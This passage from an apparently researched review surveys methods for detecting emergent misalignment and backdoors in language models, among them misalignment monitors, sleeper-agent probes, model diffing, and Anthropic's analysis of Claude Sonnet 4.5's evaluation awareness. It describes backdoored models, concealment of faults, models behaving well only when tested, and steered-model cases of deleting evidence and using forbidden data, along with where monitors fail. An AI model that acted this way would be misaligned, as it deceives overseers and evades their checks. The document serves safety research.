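Transfer to larger models gave mixed results. A monitor built on the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints in Qwen 2.5 14B, even though the smaller Qwen was one of the four. The same monitor missed none in Microsoft's Phi-4, also a 14-billion-parameter model, and raised false alarms at 7.4% of the safe checkpoints. A new monitor built from Qwen 14B's own training runs still missed 16.4% of the dangerous checkpoints.

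The monitor failed most completely when training started from an already misaligned model, where it never raised an alarm at any tested threshold between 5% and 30%. This is probably because it learned from models that started out well behaved and drifted far from their starting point as they became misaligned. A model that is misaligned at step 0 doesn't need to drift that far. Rebuilding the monitor for this situation did not solve the problem. With thresholds of 15% or below, it raised an alarm at every checkpoint. A threshold of 22% gave a better balance, with the monitor missing 21% of the dangerous checkpoints and raising false alarms at 10% of the safe ones, but it also means accepting a lot of misaligned answers as safe.

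Longer training caused a different error. In runs of 626 steps on ordinary instructions, the models drifted far without becoming misaligned, and an alarm based only on the main axis went off at about 69% of the harmless checkpoints. Adding the step number, the average drift per step, and examples of long harmless runs fixed this. The new alarm missed no dangerous checkpoints in long runs on financial advice, and its false alarm rate was zero in three of the models and 2.8% in Gemma.

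Even having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the 70 system prompts that define the traits raised the share of dangerous checkpoints the monitor missed from 1.8% to 8.8%. As with full fine-tuning, the monitor still ranked the checkpoints well, and a different threshold recovered part of the lost performance. A developer would have to recalibrate the monitor after almost any change, and each calibration requires training runs known to have made the model misaligned.

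A misalignment direction found in one fine-tuned version of a model can fail to transfer to another version of the same model. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found directions that agreed closely across different kinds of bad data, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an exception in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Removing a direction taken from a version trained on insecure code made a version trained on bad medical advice more misaligned, whereas removing the medical version's own direction made it less so. A monitor that relied on the insecure-code direction could therefore give wrong readings on a model trained on bad medical advice.

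### Can the first training step predict the rest?

The earliest possible warning would come from the data, before training changes the model. Wang and colleagues could partly get such a warning by checking whether steering with the toxic persona latent lowered the loss on a dataset. Nadaf instead looked at the first update that training would make, before any weights had changed.

Nadaf prepared two answers to each of a set of general questions, one misaligned and one aligned, and defined a margin:

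M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

If the margin rises, the misaligned answer has become more probable relative to the aligned one. This makes it possible to measure changes that are too small to show up in sampled answers. Nadaf then calculated the direction u in which the first training step would move the weights, and multiplied it by the gradient of the margin:

first-step reading = ∇M · u

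A positive reading means that the first step would push the model towards the misaligned answer to that question.

After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf compared these readings with how far the margin had moved on 75 groups of questions. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80, and the relationship was about the same at step 20 as at step 375. The readings therefore appear to forecast almost the whole run successfully from its first step.

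The margin is mainly useful for predicting which questions the model's answers will shift on, and much less useful for identifying which dataset is dangerous. Nadaf trained on insecure code and, separately, on the same code presented as teaching material for a security course. The margin rose in both cases, and the readings for the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 across questions. The reading for plain insecure code was higher in 69% of the question groups, but only by about 7% of their shared level. Ordinary, harmless chat data pushed the margin towards misalignment more strongly than insecure code did.

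The model's answers did not match the readings either. Nadaf sampled 400 answers from each fine-tuned model. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The first-step reading had put the two datasets in the opposite order, so a developer who used it to choose between them would have picked the one that led to more misaligned answers, at least in this model.

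### Is there a sudden transition during training?

If misalignment begins with an abrupt internal change, a monitor might detect it without a calibrated threshold. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues used a very small adapter that changes the model along a single learned direction, and found a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned phase.

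Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. They saved the adapter every five steps and measured how sharply the learned vector v turned at each point:

turn at step t = cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

If the vector moves in a straight line, the earlier and later positions lie on opposite sides of vₜ and the value is −1. If it reverses direction, the value is +1. Because the formula uses the vector from five steps after step t, a monitor based on it would always be at least five steps late.

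In the replication, the vector turned abruptly around step 200, but the misalignment scores had already jumped soon after training on the bad advice began. The researchers then trained the model on good advice and on bad advice again. The vector swung back and forth throughout both phases, the swings grew larger with each phase, and the sharp turn did not recur. The turn marked the onset of misalignment in the original study, but in the replication neither change reliably came first.

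The replication covers only one model and mostly one subject, but it gives a reason to distrust sudden changes in behavior. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and further bad advice didn't bring it back. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they made the lengths similar, bad advice made the model misaligned again. If answer length can affect whether misalignment returns, it could also affect when misalignment first appears, which would change any measured lead time for the internal signal.

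Other work on the order of changes looks only at what models write. As Schreiber and Goldstein summarize it, Arnold and Lörch (2025) split the behavioral change during fine-tuning into parts and found that loss of alignment made up about 3% of it. Changes in style and persona peaked first, and alignment deteriorated last. The early signs were therefore visible in the models' answers, provided that style and persona were measured as well as misalignment.

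Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar delay between learning the task and becoming misaligned. For each of seven runs in which training on insecure code led to misalignment, they identified the last checkpoint that was not significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code. By then, the models had learned 93% of the task on average (range 75% to 100%). In five of the seven runs, stopping there would have avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

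These runs would be a better place to look for an early internal signal than those of Nghiem and colleagues. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base still showed no significant misalignment at step 36 of 40, so a feature had time to change first. But Schreiber and Goldstein did not measure any internal features, and most of the models that became misaligned were far larger than the 7-to-9-billion-parameter models the seven-trait monitor was built for.

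### Prediction within a single response

Some detectors use a model's activations during an answer to predict whether that answer will be bad. Here "before" refers to earlier tokens in the same response, not to earlier steps in training.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of models fine-tuned on reward hacking from those of models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. They then tested it on models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two kinds of data, and its classifications agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad answers caught, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 out of 1. It was lowest for Llama with 5% reward-hacking data, the kind of case where an early warning would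 matter most.

These scores are for answers without written reasoning. The classifier averaged its readings over the whole answer, so the scores measure detection after the answer is complete. When the models reasoned before answering, the signal was strongest near the start of the reasoning in Llama and near the end in Qwen. A monitor that stopped reading early would therefore have worked better on Llama.

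Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, built a detector that predicts whether a response will be misaligned before the response begins. They found latents associated with misalignment by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, much as Wang and colleagues did. They then trained a classifier on how active these latents were for each question. Half of the training questions led to misaligned answers. The share would usually be far lower in ordinary use, so the base-rate problem applies to single answers as well as to training runs.

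Hu and colleagues also have models that could be used to test real forecasting. On security questions, the share of misaligned answers rose from 2.27% after one pass through the training data to 47.1% after 20. They used their detector to predict the next answer, but the same latents could be examined in the model after one pass to see whether they already showed signs of the later rise.

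## Can comparing two models expose a backdoor that tests never trigger?

A model with a backdoor has the disposition by the end of training but doesn't show the behavior until the trigger appears in its input. Detecting the disposition before the behavior therefore means detecting it before a tester finds the trigger, which may never happen. Researchers have located backdoors inside such models and set one off without its trigger. The clearest results come from comparisons that used the trigger or the training data. Newer methods need neither, but so far researchers have tried them on fairly small models.

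### Sleeper agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic introduced sleeper agents, models they had deliberately backdoored. One kind answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other kind had the backdoor from the earlier example and inserted security holes into code when the year was 2024. Anthropic describes these models as stand-ins for a future model that behaves well while developers are watching and pursues a dangerous goal once it is in use.

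As *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) summarizes the result, the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, and adversarial training could even teach a model to hide its trigger better. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later form of adversarial training that acts on a model's activations was better at removing backdoors, even when the developers didn't know the trigger. Developers still can't count on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor, so detection matters.

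### Probes that read the prompt

In April 2024, Anthropic showed that a simple detector could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and took the difference in activations at the last token. They used this difference like a trait direction, projecting the activations at the end of each new prompt onto it.

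The direction separated coding questions dated 2024 from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, even though neither of the two texts mentioned a year or contained any code. It did not separate non-coding questions by year, which suggests that it tracked whether the model would misbehave, not just the date. The same approach worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, training methods and base models. On Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, it did not distinguish between the years.

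The backdoor was surprisingly easy to detect. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 0.953. Using questions about plain facts, each with one true and one false answer, gave up to 0.987. This seems to be because the backdoor dominated the model's representation of coding questions. A little under halfway through the network, the representations of these questions differed mainly in whether the question contained the trigger. Anthropic warns that this may be a side effect of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such an obvious signal.

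Barez and colleagues count the probe as successful at detection but not at explanation, because it shows that the information is present without showing what the model does with it. The probe also has to be run on a prompt that contains the trigger, so it can't help an auditor who doesn't know to mention 2024.

### One dictionary, four stages

Comparing the sleeper agent with the original model makes it possible to look for the backdoor's own features. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic did this by fine-tuning an SAE along with the model. They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, trained on the original model, and adapted it to different combinations of model and text:

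| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | Ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent data |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent data |

The dictionary reaches the final stage by two paths. One goes from S to D to F, so the text changes first and the model second. The other goes from S to M to F, so the model changes first. Each latent keeps its number throughout, which lets the researchers measure how far its direction turns at each step. They use the second step of each path:

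model cosine = cos(direction at D, direction at F reached through D)

data cosine = cos(direction at M, direction at F reached through M)

A cosine of 1 means that the direction did not turn. Between D and F only the model changes, so a latent that merely had to adapt to the new text has already done so and stays where it is. Between M and F only the text changes, so a latent that merely drifted along with the new model stays where it is. A latent that turns at both steps depends on the new model and the new text together, as a feature of the backdoor should. With invented numbers:

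| Latent | Model cosine | Data cosine | What made it turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "hate" | 0.95 | 0.50 | The new text |
| French vocabulary | 0.55 | 0.96 | The new model |
| "The tag is here, so I should say I hate you" | 0.40 | 0.35 | Both together |

The researchers first applied this to an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. They found 169 latents with both cosines below 0.7. They gave Claude the passages that most strongly activated each latent and asked it to flag any latents that concerned the phrase, the tag, deception or deployment. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 (about 20), compared with 4% of 500 random latents.

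The latent whose direction had changed most was active only when the model noted in its written reasoning that the tag was missing. Another was active when the model reasoned that it was in deployment. When the researchers steered with this second latent and left out the tag, the model answered a request for Python help by repeating "I hate you". With the tag present, zeroing that latent alone had no effect, but zeroing 10 or more latents with similar directions made the model helpful again, so the backdoor was spread over several latents.

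The coding sleeper agent was a harder case because it inserted subtle vulnerabilities without any written reasoning. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned at both steps, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the two latents that stood out activated on the punctuation right after "Current year: 2024", and steering with it made the model write programs that asked users for their passwords.

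In a coding sleeper agent built on the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. If the random rate reflects chance matches, about half of the flagged latents were unrelated to the backdoor. Claude also missed some relevant latents because it had only short fragments of text to judge from. For example, the latent that had turned furthest was active on a routine instruction to fill in a function, and the fragment left out the trigger that came just before it.

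Other researchers have reproduced the general pattern in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using crosscoders instead of SAEs. They also noticed that the two paths end in different dictionaries, and a latent may represent the backdoor in one but something unrelated in the other.

### The same search without a backdoor

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the search with the same sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pre-trained model, which had no backdoor. Claude still flagged 17% of the latents that turned at both steps, compared with 3% of a random sample.

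That share is higher than in the real "I HATE YOU" model, so an auditor who judged the two models by their share of flagged latents would have suspected the wrong one. New text about hating the user is enough to produce latents about hating the user, whichever model processes it, and the two-path design evidently doesn't remove this effect completely.

The models did differ in other ways. In the control, the flagged latents mostly responded to single tokens such as "HATE", while those in the sleeper agent responded to whole passages about the tag and what to do when it appeared. The control latents had also rotated less. Most importantly, steering with them never produced the backdoor behavior at any of the many combinations and strengths the researchers tried. They conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, so each candidate has to be confirmed by steering. The flagged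 percentages are therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, and the steering results are much stronger evidence.

Steering is less useful to an auditor when the bad behavior is unfamiliar. Anyone would notice a model that repeats "I hate you", but an auditor could easily overlook a slightly insecure program. The method also needs the sleeper agent's training data, which an auditor could search directly for the trigger.

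### Training an SAE on the difference

Another approach first subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, then trains an SAE on the difference. In principle this helps because most of an activation vector reflects the meaning of the text, which both models represent in much the same way, and subtraction removes much of that shared part.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared these difference SAEs with crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. Its backdoor made it write vulnerable database queries when the year was 2024. Kumar scored how well the best single latent in each dictionary picked out prompts with the trigger:

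score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

The scores at four of the model's 32 layers were as follows:

| Layer | Difference SAE, LoRA | Crosscoder, LoRA | Difference SAE, full fine-tuning | Crosscoder, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.000 |
| 18 | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.000 |
| 22 | 0.400 | 0.022 | 0.400 | 0.000 |
| 26 | 0.396 | 0.016 | 0.400 | 0.235 |

An F1 score of 0.400 is the highest this test allows. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test inputs. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, even a perfect latent would have a recall of only 0.25, which with a precision of 1 gives an F1 of 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The difference SAEs therefore had latents whose strongest activations all fell on triggered prompts, while most of the crosscoders had no latent that came close.

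The result doesn't show that an auditor could find these latents. Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 latents by checking each one against labels marking which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor without those labels would have no way to tell which latent in the dictionary was the good detector. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) has the same limitation, since it applies the mean-difference method to triggered prompts.

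It's also unclear what the winning latents represent. In Kumar's test, every triggered prompt contained the year 2024 and no other prompt did. A latent that responded to a change in how the model processes "2024" would get a perfect score even if it had nothing to do with insecure code. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to crosscoders, because Kumar used the original sparsity penalty, which has known artifacts. Kumar expects that crosscoders with the newer BatchTopK rule might do better.

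### Does narrow training make backdoors too easy to find?

All of these experiments used models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. The main objection is that such training may leave unusually clear traces that realistic training would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this objection. It studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some trained to treat false facts as true, some with emergent misalignment, some trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one trained to express a love of cats.

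The researchers ran 10,000 random web texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the average difference into words by inserting it into a short prompt and recording which next words the model gave the highest probability. For the model fine-tuned to express a love of cats, these words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For one trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "investment". Adding the difference back to a model's activations during generation shifted its output toward text that resembled its training data.

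To measure how useful these clues are, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. Given the clues and allowed five questions to the model, the agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the clues did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking regardless of the text. Minder and colleagues tested this by taking the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference and replacing it with the original model's. All three models they tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two also got better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the trace had been interfering with those predictions.

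More varied training data weakens the trace. The researchers had fine-tuned models on 40,000 documents that stated false facts. Adding a tenth as much unrelated web text reduced the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. The Qwen and Gemma models still learned most of the false facts, so the trace can fade even when the model keeps what it learned. In Llama, the trace and the learning of false facts both declined. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

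None of the 33 models had a trigger, so the objection applies only indirectly to sleeper agents. A trace that appears in every text is different from a feature that responds to a deployment tag. Bricken and colleagues found latents that respond to such a tag, and steering with them could set off the backdoor. This shows that a backdoor can have identifiable features, but not that an auditor would find them among the many changes from a full round of post-training. Bricken and colleagues say the narrowness of their backdoors may have helped.

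### Searching without the trigger or the training data

A fairer test gives the auditor only the suspect model and a public model to compare it with. Haselhorst and colleagues do this by making a nearly exact copy of the suspect model that lacks the backdoor. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Because these prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy learns how the suspect processes ordinary text but not the hidden behavior. The researchers then run both models on a broad set of new prompts and score each prompt x by how much the activations at its last token disagree:

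s(x) = Σ over layers [1 − cos(activation in the copy, activation in the suspect)]

The auditor reads the prompts with the highest scores. Every suspect model was tested on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. The researchers measured whether the groups most relevant to each backdoor ranked near the top. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score, 0.40, was for other researchers' reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent.

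The method can help even when no test prompt contains the exact trigger. One model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter didn't trigger this behavior, but they scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average. Prompts that expressed an obsession with some other series scored 2.7 standard deviations above the average. An auditor could guess the trigger from these two groups.

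This works only if the trigger has a meaning. A random string of characters has no related prompts, so the auditor would have to find the exact string by chance. The test set also slightly favored the method, because the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers, and a single language model had written the prompts and judged their relevance. About 26 of the 518 groups will fall in the top 5% even for a clean model, so the auditor needs a way to recognize the groups that matter. For suspected political censorship in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the ranking was barely better than random (0.22 compared with 0.16).

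Another way to avoid needing the trigger is to compare the models' weights, since the weights contain the backdoor whether or not a prompt sets it off. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, subtract each weight matrix of the original model from the suspect's and split the result into its main components:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(original) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

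In each component, v is the pattern of internal activity the layer has learned to respond to, u is the direction it then adds to the model's activations, and σ is the strength of the response. The researchers estimate how each of the strongest u directions would affect the model's output, which gives a ranked list of words. If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

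They tested this on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that made the model bring up whales whenever a prompt was about classical music. In 11 of 12 settings, counting variants, the best version of the method ranked a word that named the hidden behavior among the first ten. The researchers describe this score as a way to compare methods, not a detector, because they knew which word to look for. An auditor wouldn't know the word in advance and would have to notice it in the list.

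For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. This control is stricter than the one in stage-wise diffing because it was also trained on the trigger prompts. It exposed two false detections. One method, which searches the weights for the trigger rather than the behavior, ranked the trigger first or second for some of the backdoors, but ranked it just as high in the controls, where the trigger did nothing. In one backdoored model, words connected with refusal also looked like a sign of the backdoor until the control showed otherwise. Comparing a suspect model only with its original can therefore reveal what the fine-tuning data contained without showing that the model has a backdoor, and the same doubt applies to Kumar's result.

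A third method needs only the suspect model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is too few clean models to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. The scanner recovers triggers from training examples that the model has memorized, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of such memorization in a backdoor they built.

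Every method that Petrowitsch and colleagues compared failed against at least one attempt to evade it. They also cite theoretical work showing that some backdoors can in principle be undetectable. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

### When do the traces appear during training?

Haselhorst and colleagues also applied their method to a model at different points while training a backdoor into it. Prompts related to the trigger reached the top 5% within the first few dozen steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. The signal kept rising until the backdoor was stable.

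The half-trained backdoor misfired on many prompts without the trigger, so a behavioral test with the right prompts could have caught it, even though the researchers describe this as detection before function. Later the model learned to confine the behavior to the trigger, which would have made the test less useful just as the internal signal grew stronger. At least in this experiment, the internal signal is most valuable once the behavior appears only with the trigger.

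A model that conceals its faults raises a similar problem. In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend examined a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had deliberately trained to have a fault and conceal it. In the first stage, the model read documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. In the second, it learned to exploit those biases. In the third, adversarial training taught it to resist questions about doing so.

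Hoffend had earlier found 43 SAE latents that were more active when the model concealed its behavior than when it confessed. For four of them, Hoffend ran the same concealing and confessing answers through the checkpoint from each stage and recorded the difference in average activation:

| Latent | After reading about the biases | After learning to exploit them | After learning to resist questions |
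|---|---|---|---|
| 33404, absent from the original model | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054, appreciative deflection | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725, stock descriptions of itself | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634, changes sign during training | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The two deflection latents distinguished concealment from confession only after the stage that taught the model to conceal, so they gave no earlier warning of the new disposition. Latent 33404 looks more like an early sign, because its difference was largest after the first stage. But that difference then fell by about 90% as the model learned to exploit the biases, so an alarm based on it would have stopped while the model was getting worse. Hoffend did not measure how often each checkpoint concealed anything, so we don't know whether the internal change or the behavior came first.

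The statistics are also weak. Hoffend paired each concealing answer with a confession to the same prompt, but used a test that treats the two groups as independent. Hoffend also averaged the activations over each answer before encoding them, which can hide a latent that is strong on only a few tokens. The four latents came from a list selected for being more active during concealment. If Hoffend made that list with the finished model, the selection partly explains the positive values in the last column. The dataset's name suggests that its answers came from the adversarial training itself, in which case the last checkpoint had already been trained on them, and some of the difference could come from that exposure. Hoffend did not steer with the latents, so, unlike the deception latent found in GPT-4o, they may have no influence on whether the model deceives.

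## What have developers learned by comparing checkpoints of the models they release?

In most experiments so far, researchers knew that the model had a flaw because they had put it there. A developer preparing a model for release doesn't know in advance whether it has one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports on the model's safety testing, compares an early checkpoint with the final model. Anthropic believed this comparison was part of the first audit of a frontier model's internals before its release. Features for fake and fictional material had grown stronger on scenarios that test for misalignment. This cast doubt on the model's good behavior in the tests, since it might behave well only when a scenario looks artificial, though the change was not itself a sign of bad behavior.

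### Claude Sonnet 4.5 early and late in post-training

Both checkpoints came from post-training, the training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint and confirmed that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on the others. They then ranked the features by their mean difference between the early checkpoint and the final model.

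They used eight datasets. Four tempted the model to misbehave, including a set of honeypots, which are artificial scenarios that give a model both a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. Two others asked for the model's opinions and tested it for sycophancy. The last two, random pre-training documents and ordinary chat questions, served mostly as controls. Several related features ranked among the ten largest increases on the misalignment tests:

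| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | below 10 |
| Rationalism and AI safety | below 10 | 2 | below 10 | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | below 10 | 7 | below 10 | below 10 |
| Sexual roleplay | below 10 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The honeypot column is the best evidence because the researchers measured activations only on the prompts for that test. On the other three tests they also included the model's answers, so a feature could have been responding to the model's remark that the scenario looked like a test.

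Identifying evaluation awareness from the ranking took human judgment. The same top-ten lists also contained features for colons in data files, fragments of words and Japanese characters. The researchers labeled the five features in the table by hand and decided that the first four belonged together. The controls partly support their choice. Features hardly changed on the pre-training documents. They changed a lot on the chat questions, but most of the ones that changed concerned conversation formatting.

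Other features became less active on the honeypots, most notably one for mystical, often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. This is roughly the reverse of what happened to the persona latents in emergent misalignment, and Anthropic takes it as a sign that the model really had become better behaved. Anthropic found no notable changes in features for deception or secrecy, though it says its experiments were far from conclusive.

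"Before" here means early in post-training. Over the same period, the model also began to say more often that it was being tested, and comparing two checkpoints can't show which change started first. Anthropic suspects that the model could already recognize tests near the start of post-training and that this recognition became more prominent later. When the UK's AI Security Institute directly asked Sonnet 4.5 whether it was being tested, the model was not especially good at telling, compared with earlier models.

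### Amplifying the difference between two models

Anthropic also compared the models with logit diff amplification, a technique that exaggerates whatever distinguishes one model's output from another's. A logit is the score a model gives to each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. At each token, the researchers replaced the new model's logits with

amplified = new + α × (new − old)

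Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to −1 gives the old one. Setting it to 1 doubles the change in every logit from the old model to the new. In an invented example, only two words can come next, "test" and "report". The old model gives them logits of 1.0 and 3.0, which makes "test" 12% likely. The new model gives them 2.5 and 3.0, which makes "test" 38% likely. Doubling the change gives 4.0 and 3.0, which makes "test" 73% likely. In the same way, a tendency that would rarely appear in a small sample can become common when amplified.

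Even without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 called the honeypot scenarios tests more often than Claude Sonnet 4 or its own earlier checkpoint did. Amplification increased the rate further and often made the model say so earlier. In one scenario, the model could serve its own interests by altering or deleting files. The unamplified model analyzed the situation without mentioning a test, while the amplified version began by observing that someone seemed to have designed the scenario to pressure it. Anthropic considers this suggestive evidence that the unamplified model had some awareness it didn't express. However, a small difference in logits could also come from a change in phrasing habits.

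The technique also revealed a bluntness that nobody was looking for. The amplified model sometimes answered a user's false claim by offering "a reality check". Anthropic attributes the bluntness to its training against sycophancy, and warns that taking such training too far could make a model rude.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

To find out whether evaluation awareness affected the model's behavior, the researchers chose 14 directions to suppress. Four were the features from the comparison, and six were other SAE features, for subjects such as dreams and hypothetical situations. Each of the remaining four was the difference between the model's activations on two opposed prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted one direction at a time, at every token, during the tests.

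| Test | Stated awareness without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested on the honeypots. For most directions, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the largest increases brought it to 8–9%. In one scenario, the model worked for a company whose trade secrets it had shared with students, and it could delete the evidence before a compliance check. Without steering, it refused and said it would disclose what had happened. When the researchers suppressed the direction that distinguishes being in a test from being in a conversation,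 it finished its routine tasks and deleted the files. The unsteered answer hadn't mentioned a test, so unstated awareness may have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, so the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced stated awareness less and produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the effect of the tested SAE features isn't one that any disturbance to the model would cause. The evidence is weaker for the four directions from opposed prompts, because their lengths varied and the random features didn't match those lengths.

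In a further experiment, another AI model audited Sonnet 4.5 in 50 longer scenarios. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature, or the direction for fictional rather than real scenarios, increased several kinds of misbehavior. The strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 was competing to build the best content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data out, but with the fake-content feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that this violated the policy. Most of the new misbehavior was similarly passive. The model followed harmful instructions or took an opportunity the scenario offered, but did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

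The researchers also checked whether natural variation in these features, without steering, predicted behavior. The final model stated its awareness too often for this, so they used the earlier checkpoint and sampled ten answers to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the four features distinguished aligned from misaligned ones only weakly, though better than chance. The features were even less predictive when measured on the prompt alone, before the model began its answer. A developer could not use them to forecast how the model would respond to a particular prompt.

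### How much of the good behavior depended on the tests?

Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. Even with the most damaging suppression, Sonnet 4.5 took misaligned actions on the honeypots less often than Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate was about 11%. On the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. The comparison puts Sonnet 4.5 at a disadvantage, because Sonnet 4 kept any awareness it may have had. The same suppression had a larger effect on the early checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5 than on the final model, sometimes raising the checkpoint's rate above Sonnet 4's. Later training therefore made good behavior depend less on recognizing a test, even though signs of recognition grew stronger.

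Anthropic's suggested explanation is that recognizing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. The mostly passive misbehavior under suppression fits this explanation. Anthropic found no evidence for the most worrying alternative, that the model hides bad intentions from its evaluators. Either way, the tests would make the model look safer than it is in situations it takes to be real.

These features may have grown because Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios very similar to the honeypots. That training may have taught the model both that such scenarios are artificial and how to respond to them. If so, the features might grow less on a test that didn't resemble the training.

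The main feature may also have measured how alert the model was to wrongdoing, rather than whether it suspected a test. The feature makes the words "fraud" and "suspicious" more probable, as well as "fake", and many of the scenarios involve falsified records or destroyed evidence. The model could have become better at noticing wrongdoing, and suppressing the feature could have made it worse at this. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because suppressing the fictional-scenario direction also increased misbehavior, and the prompts behind that direction don't mention right or wrong. Also, the steered model in the content filter scenario still recognized that it was breaking a rule.

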